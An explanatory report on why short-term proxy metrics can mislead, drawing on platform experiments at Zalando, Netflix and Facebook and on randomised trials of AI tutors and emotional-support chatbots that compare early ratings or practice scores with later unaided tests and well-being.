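Finding a better proxy from past experiments is difficult even for a large company. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 69 candidate proxies in 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the long-term metric reflected real differences between the changes tested, and the rest was sampling error.

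This error can also create a false trial-level association. If one group happens to have keener customers, its early and late figures will both be higher, even if the change being tested does nothing. Over many such experiments, effects on the proxy will seem to predict effects on the outcome. Analysts can avoid this by measuring the effect on the proxy in a random half of the customers and the effect on the outcome in the other half. At Zalando, using the same customers for both raised the apparent benefit of decisions based on a proxy chosen in the usual way from 0.249 to 0.562.

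Individual-level associations were still useful there, because proxies more closely related to the long-term metric across customers also tended to track it better across experiments (rank correlation 0.65). In the breast cancer trials, by contrast, a strong association across patients did little to predict which treatments would work.

Sometimes the target is available in time but is too noisy to use alone. Most changes to a subscription service affect retention, the share of members who stay, too little for an everyday test to detect. For such cases, Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted score, which Netflix has used:

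score = a × (measured effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (measured effect on retention)

The weight a is between 0 and 1. It is higher when the proxy's effects have tracked retention closely in past experiments. It falls towards zero as the test gets larger, because a very large test can measure retention accurately without the proxy.

### The right sign but the wrong size

The workshop's experts mostly judged early readings by whether they led to the same decision as later ones, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The early employment gain in Riverside shrank in a similar way.

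Other effects grow over time. According to the workshop report, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, only about 15% of it will have appeared by the end of a seven-day test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes two long experiments at the social network WeChat, each with over a million users. In both, forecasts that allowed the effect to change over time were more accurate than those that assumed it would stay constant.

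Running an experiment for even one more week can change its estimate. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) compared 7-day and 14-day results for metrics with a statistically significant effect in the first week. The 14-day estimate fell outside the first week's 95% confidence interval 9% of the time. If it were a simple average of two identical weeks with equal amounts of data, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

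Archie Abrams, head of growth at the e-commerce company Shopify, said in *Breaking the rules of growth*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, that 30% to 40% of experiments with positive short-term results had no long-term impact. Shopify has not published the data behind this figure. In the cases Abrams described, the early metric differed from the target, which was merchants' sales a year later, so they don't contradict the argument for measuring the target itself early.

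### Three changes that reversed

Three well-known reversals came from experiments that companies kept running. Such experiments usually need a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that does not get the change for a long time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the Facebook filter and YouTube experiments, and the 2026 workshop report adds the one on notifications.

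| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave a random group fewer quality filters | After one month, about 0.4% more items viewed | After two years, lower overall activity |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, more time spent than in the control group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout's |

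In all three cases, the early and late results both measured use of the service, so even the target outcome, when measured early, moved in the opposite direction from the long-term result. The changes also all affected the quality of what people received. The Facebook filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and against sites built mainly to show adverts. Clickbait gets clicks at first, but readers who are disappointed often enough may later open the app less. Trivial notifications may likewise bring people back at first, until they learn to ignore them.

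None of the three experiments tested this explanation directly, but a trial at the search engine Bing supports it. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that a search engine judged by its number of searches would therefore appear to improve as its results got worse. The workshop's experts listed changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some price tests among the main cases where reversals occur.

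Netflix's two-month comparison could easily have missed reversals as slow as Facebook's. The early effects were also tiny, and detecting a change of half a percent takes a very large experiment. (The two-year result has another possible explanation. If Facebook improved its filters during that time and the group missed the improvements too, the later result reflects more than the original change.)

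Sending fewer notifications does not always reduce use, even at first. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram switched from choosing the notifications people were most likely to click on to choosing those most likely to change what people did. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. Someone who was about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification, so a high click rate can make a useless notification look effective.

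### Metric gaming and missing experiments

A proxy can also stop working because of how staff try to improve it. The workshop report calls this *metric gaming*. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made more people active on day 7 also made more people active on day 60. A team that needs a good day-7 figure could send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on day 7 because of the reminder, not because the product had become more useful to them. The past experiments tested different kinds of changes, so their results can't reliably predict how the notifications would affect activity on day 60.

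Most of the experts therefore thought that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiment, and that one learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix followed this principle when it developed a new proxy. Netflix used 123 past tests, chosen because they were similar to the tests it would later use the proxy to evaluate. All of them aimed to increase engagement through changes within the product. But choosing similar tests does not keep a proxy reliable if a team later finds a new way to raise it.

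The available long experiments are also unrepresentative. Teams usually stop a test early if the results are very bad, so nobody learns what would have happened later. They often stop very successful tests early too, and launch the change to everyone. Long holdouts are expensive, so companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. As a result, platforms have more evidence about whether early gains last than about whether early losses do.

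Stopping tests after an early fall in use can make reversals seem rarer than they are. Two of the three reversals in the table began with such a fall, and a company that always stopped at that point would never have discovered them. The experts may be right that published work exaggerates reversals, but this selection also hides some. An *audit experiment* would avoid the problem by running a randomised test on a random share of the decisions that would otherwise rest on the proxy alone.

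### How far this applies to education and therapy

The experts listed several situations in which measuring the target early may work poorly, and education fits most of them. Some targets have no obvious early version. An 11-year-old cannot sit the exam for 16-year-olds, and a practice score earned with a tutor's help measures something else. Other targets are rare or one-off events, such as booking a trip, and finishing school is also one. Early measurement may also work poorly for new products and radical changes, and an AI tutor changes a child's schooling much more than a new ranking changes a video service.

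Therapy is a closer match, because a patient can answer the same symptom questionnaire next week and next year. But a course of therapy ends, and its effect may then fade. In the Pakistani trial of therapy for depressed pregnant women, most of the early difference in depression rates had disappeared after seven years, so the early result showed the right direction for the lasting benefit but poorly predicted its size.

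Short tests also tend to include too many heavy users, since someone who doesn't open the app during the test can't be counted. This may matter little for a streaming service, but the people who rarely open a therapy app could include those who have recovered and those too unwell to use it. The effect on either group might differ from the effect on regular users.

Mistakes also do more harm in these fields. Netflix can restore an old ranking within days and lose some viewing time, but a pupil who spends a year with a bad tutor cannot get that year back. Netflix can also reasonably accept missing some improvements in return for speed because it runs thousands of cheap tests, whereas schools and clinics do not.

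The biggest difference is that the platforms' long-term outcome is continued use over months, which is only a proxy for benefit to the user. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or well-being enough for typical experiments to measure, so platforms have little evidence on whether changes that increase use also make people better off. In education and therapy, success can even reduce use, a problem the designers of the low-salt reminders foresaw.

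Platforms try to measure what users think. YouTube says its recommendations use survey responses as well as clicks and watch time. Few users answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers. One platform told Cunningham's group that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers.

Companies can measure benefit more directly, but they need a separate study to do it. For nine years, Facebook showed no adverts in the newsfeeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) estimated how much Facebook was worth to 53,083 users with and without adverts. They used an experiment on giving up Facebook that gave participants a reason to answer honestly, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and the value people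 place on a service is not the same as its effect on their lives. Even if a tutoring company's two-week usage figures perfectly predicted two years of usage, it would need a study of this sort to measure benefit, with a test of what pupils can do unaided.

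## AI tutors: scores during practice and scores without help

A practice score measures what a pupil can do during a lesson, with the explanation still fresh and often with help on the screen. Schools want pupils to solve the same kind of problem weeks later, on their own. Psychologists showed long before chatbots existed that a way of studying can improve performance during practice but worsen later performance without help.

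### Rereading, recall and professors

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 undergraduates two short science passages to read for seven minutes each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tried to recall. Those tested after two days did better on the passage they had tried to recall, remembering 68% of it and 54% of the one they had reread. Among those tested after a week, the figures were 56% and 42%.

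A second experiment, with 180 students and one passage each, used larger doses of both methods.

| Study method | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in four periods | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled once | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled three times | 71% | 61% |

Students in the first group got through the passage about 14 times, and those in the last group only three or four times. (The recall periods in this experiment were longer than the reading periods, so the first experiment is the fairer comparison of the two methods. The gap between 56% and 61% could also be due to chance.)

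An algorithm that chose study methods by test results after five minutes would pick four periods of reading, but students who studied that way remembered the least a week later. Students had no help on the test after five minutes either, so removing help does not by itself make a test a good proxy. The test also has to come late enough for some forgetting to happen, and in the first experiment two days was late enough.

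Something similar can happen over a whole course. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared how a professor's students did in that professor's course with how they did in the next ones. It used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take certain follow-on courses. Because the later courses were compulsory, a professor could not look good just because weak students had dropped the subject.

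On average, professors who raised achievement in their own course lowered it in the courses that followed. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, notes that the data covered more than 10,000 students and that the negative correlation was small. A professor's results in the introductory course were therefore a weak and negative predictor of results in later courses. In a 2008 draft, Carrell and West reported that students of experienced and senior mathematics and science professors tended to do worse in the introductory course and better afterwards. One plausible explanation is that some of the less experienced professors taught closely to the exam.

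Both studies used random assignment and ordinary tests taken without help, but in Project STAR the end-of-year test scores were a fair guide to a classroom's effect on later earnings.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems.

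Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to help the pupil solve the current problem. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had much fuller instructions. For every practice problem, the school's teachers contributed a correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, which were included in these instructions. The instructions also required the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

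The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without one, as a percentage of full marks.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The exam loss is statistically significant, but it could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, more than doubling them, and had no detectable effect on exam scores, with a range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. GPT Tutor's safeguards therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but the higher practice scores came with no detectable learning beyond what pupils got from their textbooks.

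Whether practice scores mislead depends on which options a school is comparing. A school that used them to choose between the two chatbots would correctly pick GPT Tutor. But if it used them to decide whether to add GPT Base to ordinary lessons, it would add the chatbot and its pupils would learn less.

GPT Base could have harmed pupils' learning by giving them wrong answers, or by acting as a "crutch" that let them copy answers without working through the problem. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The most common message pupils sent was "What is the answer?" Pupils' loss on an exam problem was not detectably larger when GPT Base tended to make errors of logic on the matching practice problem, although arithmetic errors may have done some damage. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the crutch was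 the main cause. If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

The school also counted practice scores towards pupils' grades. This gave pupils a reason to get the practice problems right by whatever means, so they were optimising the proxy too.

The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so it measured performance without help but not after a delay. A week later, the harm from GPT Base might have faded as lessons moved on, or a benefit from GPT Tutor might have appeared as pupils in the other classes began to forget.

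### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils for much longer. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available with one click. Khanmigo asks guiding questions rather than giving answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included some practice software but no AI tutor.

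Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, and 96% of those with matched records in the second year sent Khanmigo at least one message. A count of users would therefore have made the tutor look successful. But the median pupil sent no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on a suggested prompt, and fewer than 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

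The district tests every pupil in maths each term, without help from Khanmigo. Pupils in the chosen grades gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the others, with a standard error of 0.6. Over a school year this is about 0.06 SD, with a range from just below zero to 0.13. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The difference could easily be due to chance.

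In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, chose to "anchor on" a larger figure of 0.14 SD. This is the second-year effect scaled up to account for pupils who had left remedial maths by then, so it applies to those who stayed in the programme for the full year. It is based on the same evidence as the 0.08 SD estimate and is no more certain.

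The gains probably came more from the practice than from the tutor. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo, using the same maths test, estimated a gain of about 0.005 SD per hour of practice, and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time best. In this trial, the gain was 0.007 SD per hour. The trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice programme, because every pupil who got Khanmigo also got the programme. But pupils seldom used the tutor, so it cannot have done much good or harm.

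Nobody yet knows whether the gains last. Pupils who had the programme only in the first year were 0.06 SD ahead in the second, but the standard error was also 0.06, so the result fits equally well with the gain having lasted or disappeared. Results from the state's test were not yet available. They will be a useful check because Khan Academy also uses scores from the district's test to choose each pupil's exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well.

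### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

The largest reported loss comes from the University of Maryland, which tested an AI study assistant in the autumn of 2025 before offering it to all 40,000 students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the professor had selected. Professors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor.

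Liu, Sweet and colleagues analysed results for 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, by 0.90 SD. Students were also active on the course site on fewer days (0.51 SD) and viewed fewer pages (0.37 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

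A fall in page views may be harmless, since a student can ask the assistant for a deadline instead of looking it up. Missed quizzes and assignments are harder to explain this way. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Unlike the Turkish chatbots, the assistant did not raise scores even on work students did with it available. Its estimated effects on homework ranged from zero to negative.

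These estimates are much less precise than one would expect from 2,379 students. Students in one class share a professor, a syllabus and a marking style, so the trial is closer to one with 30 participants. When the team included courses that were similar but not identical, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD and was significant only at the 10% level. If the p-value lay between 0.05 and 0.10, the standard error was about 0.15 to 0.18 SD, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The official abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* gives only the 0.37 figure. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. Many courses give marks for handing work in, so missing assignments may have lowered some grades directly.

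Even so, the results in Maryland and Tennessee look different, and the most likely reason is what each tool replaced. Pupils in Tennessee had a fixed, supervised session in which they had to practise, and Khanmigo would not do the work for them. Maryland's students chose when to use the assistant, and some seem to have used it in place of quizzes, discussions and questions to the professor. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But the trials also differed in the students' age, the subjects, the outcome and what the control group did, so neither result is much evidence of how the other tool would have done in its place.

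### Delayed tests in the Stanford reviews

Both trials appeared too late for the most thorough review of the field, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, which covers papers up to June 2026. Their review, from November 2026, draws on 52 papers, 42 of them about tools for students. They concluded that the evidence still does not show whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains. In March 2026, an earlier review from the same group, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence about AI in education. In those studies, students usually did better while they had the tool, and results without it were mixed.

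They don't say how many studies tested students without AI. Their summaries explicitly describe such a test in about ten of the 42 studies, and many of the others used an exam or post-test that students probably took without AI. The summaries mention a delayed or retention test in only seven studies and give the length of the delay in four.

| Students | Comparison | Delay | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
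| 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI or traditional resources for a new technical topic | One week | Higher knowledge scores with AI |
| 58 US high school pupils | Interactive AI platform or digital textbook | 3 to 7 days | Higher scores with AI |
| 22 US programming students | AI coding assistant or human partner | About one week | No better after using AI |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT or traditional resources for a presentation | 45 days | Lower understanding after using AI |

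So gains can last for a week. In both successful trials, students had also done better on a test right after studying, so the early result was in the same direction as the later one. But a week is a short time, and one of the two trials had only 58 participants.

The other three studies are less encouraging. An experiment with 6,997 American middle school pupils found that an AI tutor slowed down maths practice and did not improve overall scores on a delayed test. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered less of a text after studying it with a chatbot than after taking notes. The seventh study was not randomised. It used 3.2 million interactions on a maths platform to compare problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with graph-based problems, which are not. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised.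 On supervised retention tests, their odds of getting the easily pasted problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems.

Several larger trials found gains on tests given at the end of a programme rather than after a delay. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations among 1,423 pupils.

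In a trial in Taiwan, 770 high school pupils used the same AI tutor during a five-month Python course. For some pupils, an algorithm chose the next problem using fast signals from how they were working, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. The fast signals were evidently useful for choosing problems, and the researchers could show this only because the pupils took an unaided exam at the end.

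Two trials in the review also give some evidence against the lesson many people drew from Turkey, that a tutor should hold back answers. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in Germany studied a textbook chapter for an exam with a cash or similar reward. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. In the other trial, American students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Both trials tested students soon after they studied, which could have favoured the easier method, as the five-minute test favoured rereading. Motivated adults may also read explanations that a 15-year-old with a graded worksheet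 would skip.

### Which early measures deserve some trust

A test taken without help, at least a few days after the lesson, is the strongest candidate for a short-term proxy. It avoids two known sources of error, because the tool can't supply the answers and the student has had time to forget. Software can also run such a test easily, by bringing back a question on last week's topic with the help switched off. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two kinds of hint, a company would need about 2 × 7.84 / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 pupils in each group, and a popular tutor has that many in a day.

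The test questions should go beyond the ones pupils practised. In the experiment with 6,997 pupils, the AI tutor improved scores when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, but only on one practised item, not on the broader test. An algorithm rewarded for scores on that item would have learned to drill pupils on it.

Researchers can only partly trust such a test, because no trial of an AI tutor has yet shown that a gain after a week predicts a gain after a year, and the gains from preschool programmes often shrank over that time. Researchers can measure results after a year if they plan for it. In a trial of ASSISTments, an older maths platform, seventh-grade teachers used the software and the researchers measured their pupils' maths at the end of eighth grade, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation.

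Accuracy with help available has been a poor measure of whether a tool teaches anything. The clearest evidence comes from Turkey, but the reviews contain other examples. In an American university course, early access to AI feedback raised homework scores over a semester but had no significant effect on unaided exam scores. In another, students who received AI-assisted comments on their essays wrote better revisions but did no better on a later test. Accuracy with help is safer to use for choosing between two wordings of a hint.

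Students' own judgements have been no better than practice scores as a guide to learning. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who had only read the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, and they remembered the least. Turkish pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. The English pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and found it more helpful. At the Air Force Academy, student evaluations predicted achievement in the current course but were much less useful for predicting achievement in the next. Satisfaction sometimes rises with learning, as in the trial with 58 high school pupils. But effortful study often feels worse at the time, so training a tutor on user approval could reward it for removing the effort.

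Time on task doesn't reliably show how much students learn, whether it rises or falls. The Brazilian students with ChatGPT prepared their presentations in 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but scored lower on a test 45 days later. The tutor that slowed down maths practice made each question take longer without improving what pupils retained. Usage figures are also hard to interpret because keen pupils use everything more. Barshay describes a non-randomised study in which regular users of a maths tool called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

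Skills mastered per week and course participation also look promising as fast measures. Among the Tennessee pupils with Khanmigo, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with test scores 0.015 SD higher, after adjusting for earlier scores. Minutes of practice and conversations with the tutor did not improve the prediction once skills were included. In Maryland, course participation fell along with grades, and a university could have seen the drop in participation within weeks. The Tennessee result is an individual-level association, and the Maryland result comes from a single trial in which participation may have counted towards the grade. Testing either measure properly would take several trials that record it alongside a delayed exam.

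## Chatbots for advice and emotional support: mood today and well-being weeks later

In a spring 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults, a third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot company can quickly see whether users enjoyed a conversation, but not whether they are less lonely or depressed a month later.

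### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama, an open model whose internal calculations the team could alter. They trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that made the model warmer when they added it to those calculations and colder when they subtracted it. Warm versions joked, described feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while cold versions were formal and distant.

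The team randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). It also randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to debate British government policy. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed until the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the lead was roughly

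lead in session n = 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1)

On that trend it would disappear about twelve sessions after the trial ended, though nobody measured whether the trend continued.

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, which is the urge to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction may crave a drug more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found a much milder form of this pattern. While liking for the warm versions fell, participants' sadness that the conversations were over increased each week, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had talked to a warm version were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although they felt less understood by the chatbot than before.

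Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Random ups and downs in ratings would put many people in this group, so that figure means little by itself. The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the group.

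The team measured psychosocial health, the outcome that matters here, before and after the four weeks with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, range −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, range −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow enough to rule out a sizeable benefit within a month. But the study compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show how either kind compares with no chatbot. The participants were also a cross-section of the population, and people who are already well have less to gain.

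People who discussed emotional matters rated their first conversation 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did. After a month, their emotional health was slightly worse than the policy group's, by 0.06 SD (range 0.01 to 0.11). A designer who chose topics by first-session ratings would therefore have picked the topic with the worse outcome. The emotional conversations probably did no direct harm, since people who had them for a month ended up about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the policy debates helped people slightly.

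Immediate mood was no better a guide to long-term outcomes. Participants felt 2.5 points more positive on average right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this difference also faded over the month.

First-session ratings overstate lasting approval because people haven't yet had time to get used to the chatbot. Developers commonly train models on preferences people express after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing. Those first-session ratings are still enough to tell which version people find more engaging, since the warm versions were also ahead on day 20. But the size of the lead matters when a developer has to weigh engagement against something else. A developer willing to accept the extra attachment for a six-point gain in engagement would choose a warm version based on the first day's figures, but a cold one based on the last day's.

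Asking participants whether the chatbot was helpful would have been more informative. They rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout, and the two versions had equal effects on health. Over the month, they rated emotional conversations as less helpful than policy debates, and the emotional conversations were associated with slightly worse health. Two comparisons in one trial are weak evidence that the measure is reliable, but a company could easily test it again.

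Commercial chatbots are already fairly warm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found the typical 2025 model about as warm as their own chatbot at a strength of 0.28. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of 0.5, and the warmest version was less popular.

### Advice that people followed

A company could also judge a chatbot by whether people act on its advice. This looks like a stronger measure than a rating because it concerns behaviour outside the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to the same model about their hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a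 second survey two to three weeks later.

| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being right after the chat, compared with hobby chat | 0.09 lower | |
| Well-being after two to three weeks, compared with hobby chat | No detectable difference (0.02 lower, range 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher) | |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and life in general. Its early dip was relative to the hobby group, whose mood had risen during their conversation. By the second survey, both groups had returned to roughly where they started.

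The 75.6% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the hobby group also followed advice. Chatbots offer suggestions even in conversations about hobbies such as gardening. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Within the advice group, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the well-being score at the second survey. The hobby group showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.17, so an evaluator who saw only the advice group's records might wrongly conclude that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both take advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Although following advice was clearly associated with greater improvement across individuals, the conversations that led more people to follow advice did not leave people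 feeling better.

But the trial can't show that following advice is useless. The advice conversations raised the share of followers by 16 percentage points. If the whole 0.11 were a real effect of following the advice, the conversations would raise average well-being by only 0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02, which is too small for this trial to detect. A company could therefore report a large, real effect on behaviour while the average effect on its users' well-being was close to zero.

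Giving the model details about the participant, such as age and survey answers, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In this case, well-being at the second survey was also 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. Even so, personalised advice did no better than the hobby chat.

Talking to a chatbot about a problem looks better than writing about hurt feelings alone but worse than chatting about hobbies, so the choice of comparison matters. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked 334 people to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as gratitude, guilt and depression, and 193 others to write about the same subjects alone. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, especially when the subject was painful. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of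 cases, and on painful subjects users gradually took on some of that tone. Heffner and colleagues asked only how people felt at that moment, so they can't show whether the improvement outlasted the session.

### Three trials in which chatbots helped

The chatbots in those trials were not designed as treatment. Chatbots that were have done better, at least for as long as researchers have followed their users.

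Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Its developers trained it on dialogues that experts wrote in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change how they respond to them. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) summarises Therabot's first randomised trial, in adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a single 20-minute session with a chatbot called overit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app with an AI coach, on students at three American colleges.

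| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison group | Missing at the end | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | Waiting list | 7 people | Week 8, with the chatbot still available |
| overit | 254 | Surveys only | About a third | About 36 days after the session |
| Flourish | 486 | Usual college support, no app | About 28% | Week 6, with the app still in use |

Therabot has the strongest results. Over four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 fell by 6.1 points among people given the chatbot and by 2.6 among those on the waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the eight-week falls as 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the difference between the groups was about the same at eight weeks (3.7 points) as at four (3.5). The effects on anxiety and worries about weight were also large at four weeks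 and somewhat smaller at eight.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes the result as an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure is the chatbot group's entire improvement, but over eight weeks people on the waiting list improved more than half as much without a chatbot, partly because people tend to join such trials when they feel at their worst. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have spent weeks with an app may answer a questionnaire more hopefully than people still waiting to use it.

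Staff also read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The result therefore applies to a supervised chatbot. The summary calls for a trial against an active comparison, such as the same amount of time with a therapist.

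The overit chatbot asked users to describe beliefs they had formed since the breakup, such as that nobody would love them again, and then to weigh the evidence and consider other explanations. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among users and by 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 SD. At about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points respectively, a difference of 0.26 SD.

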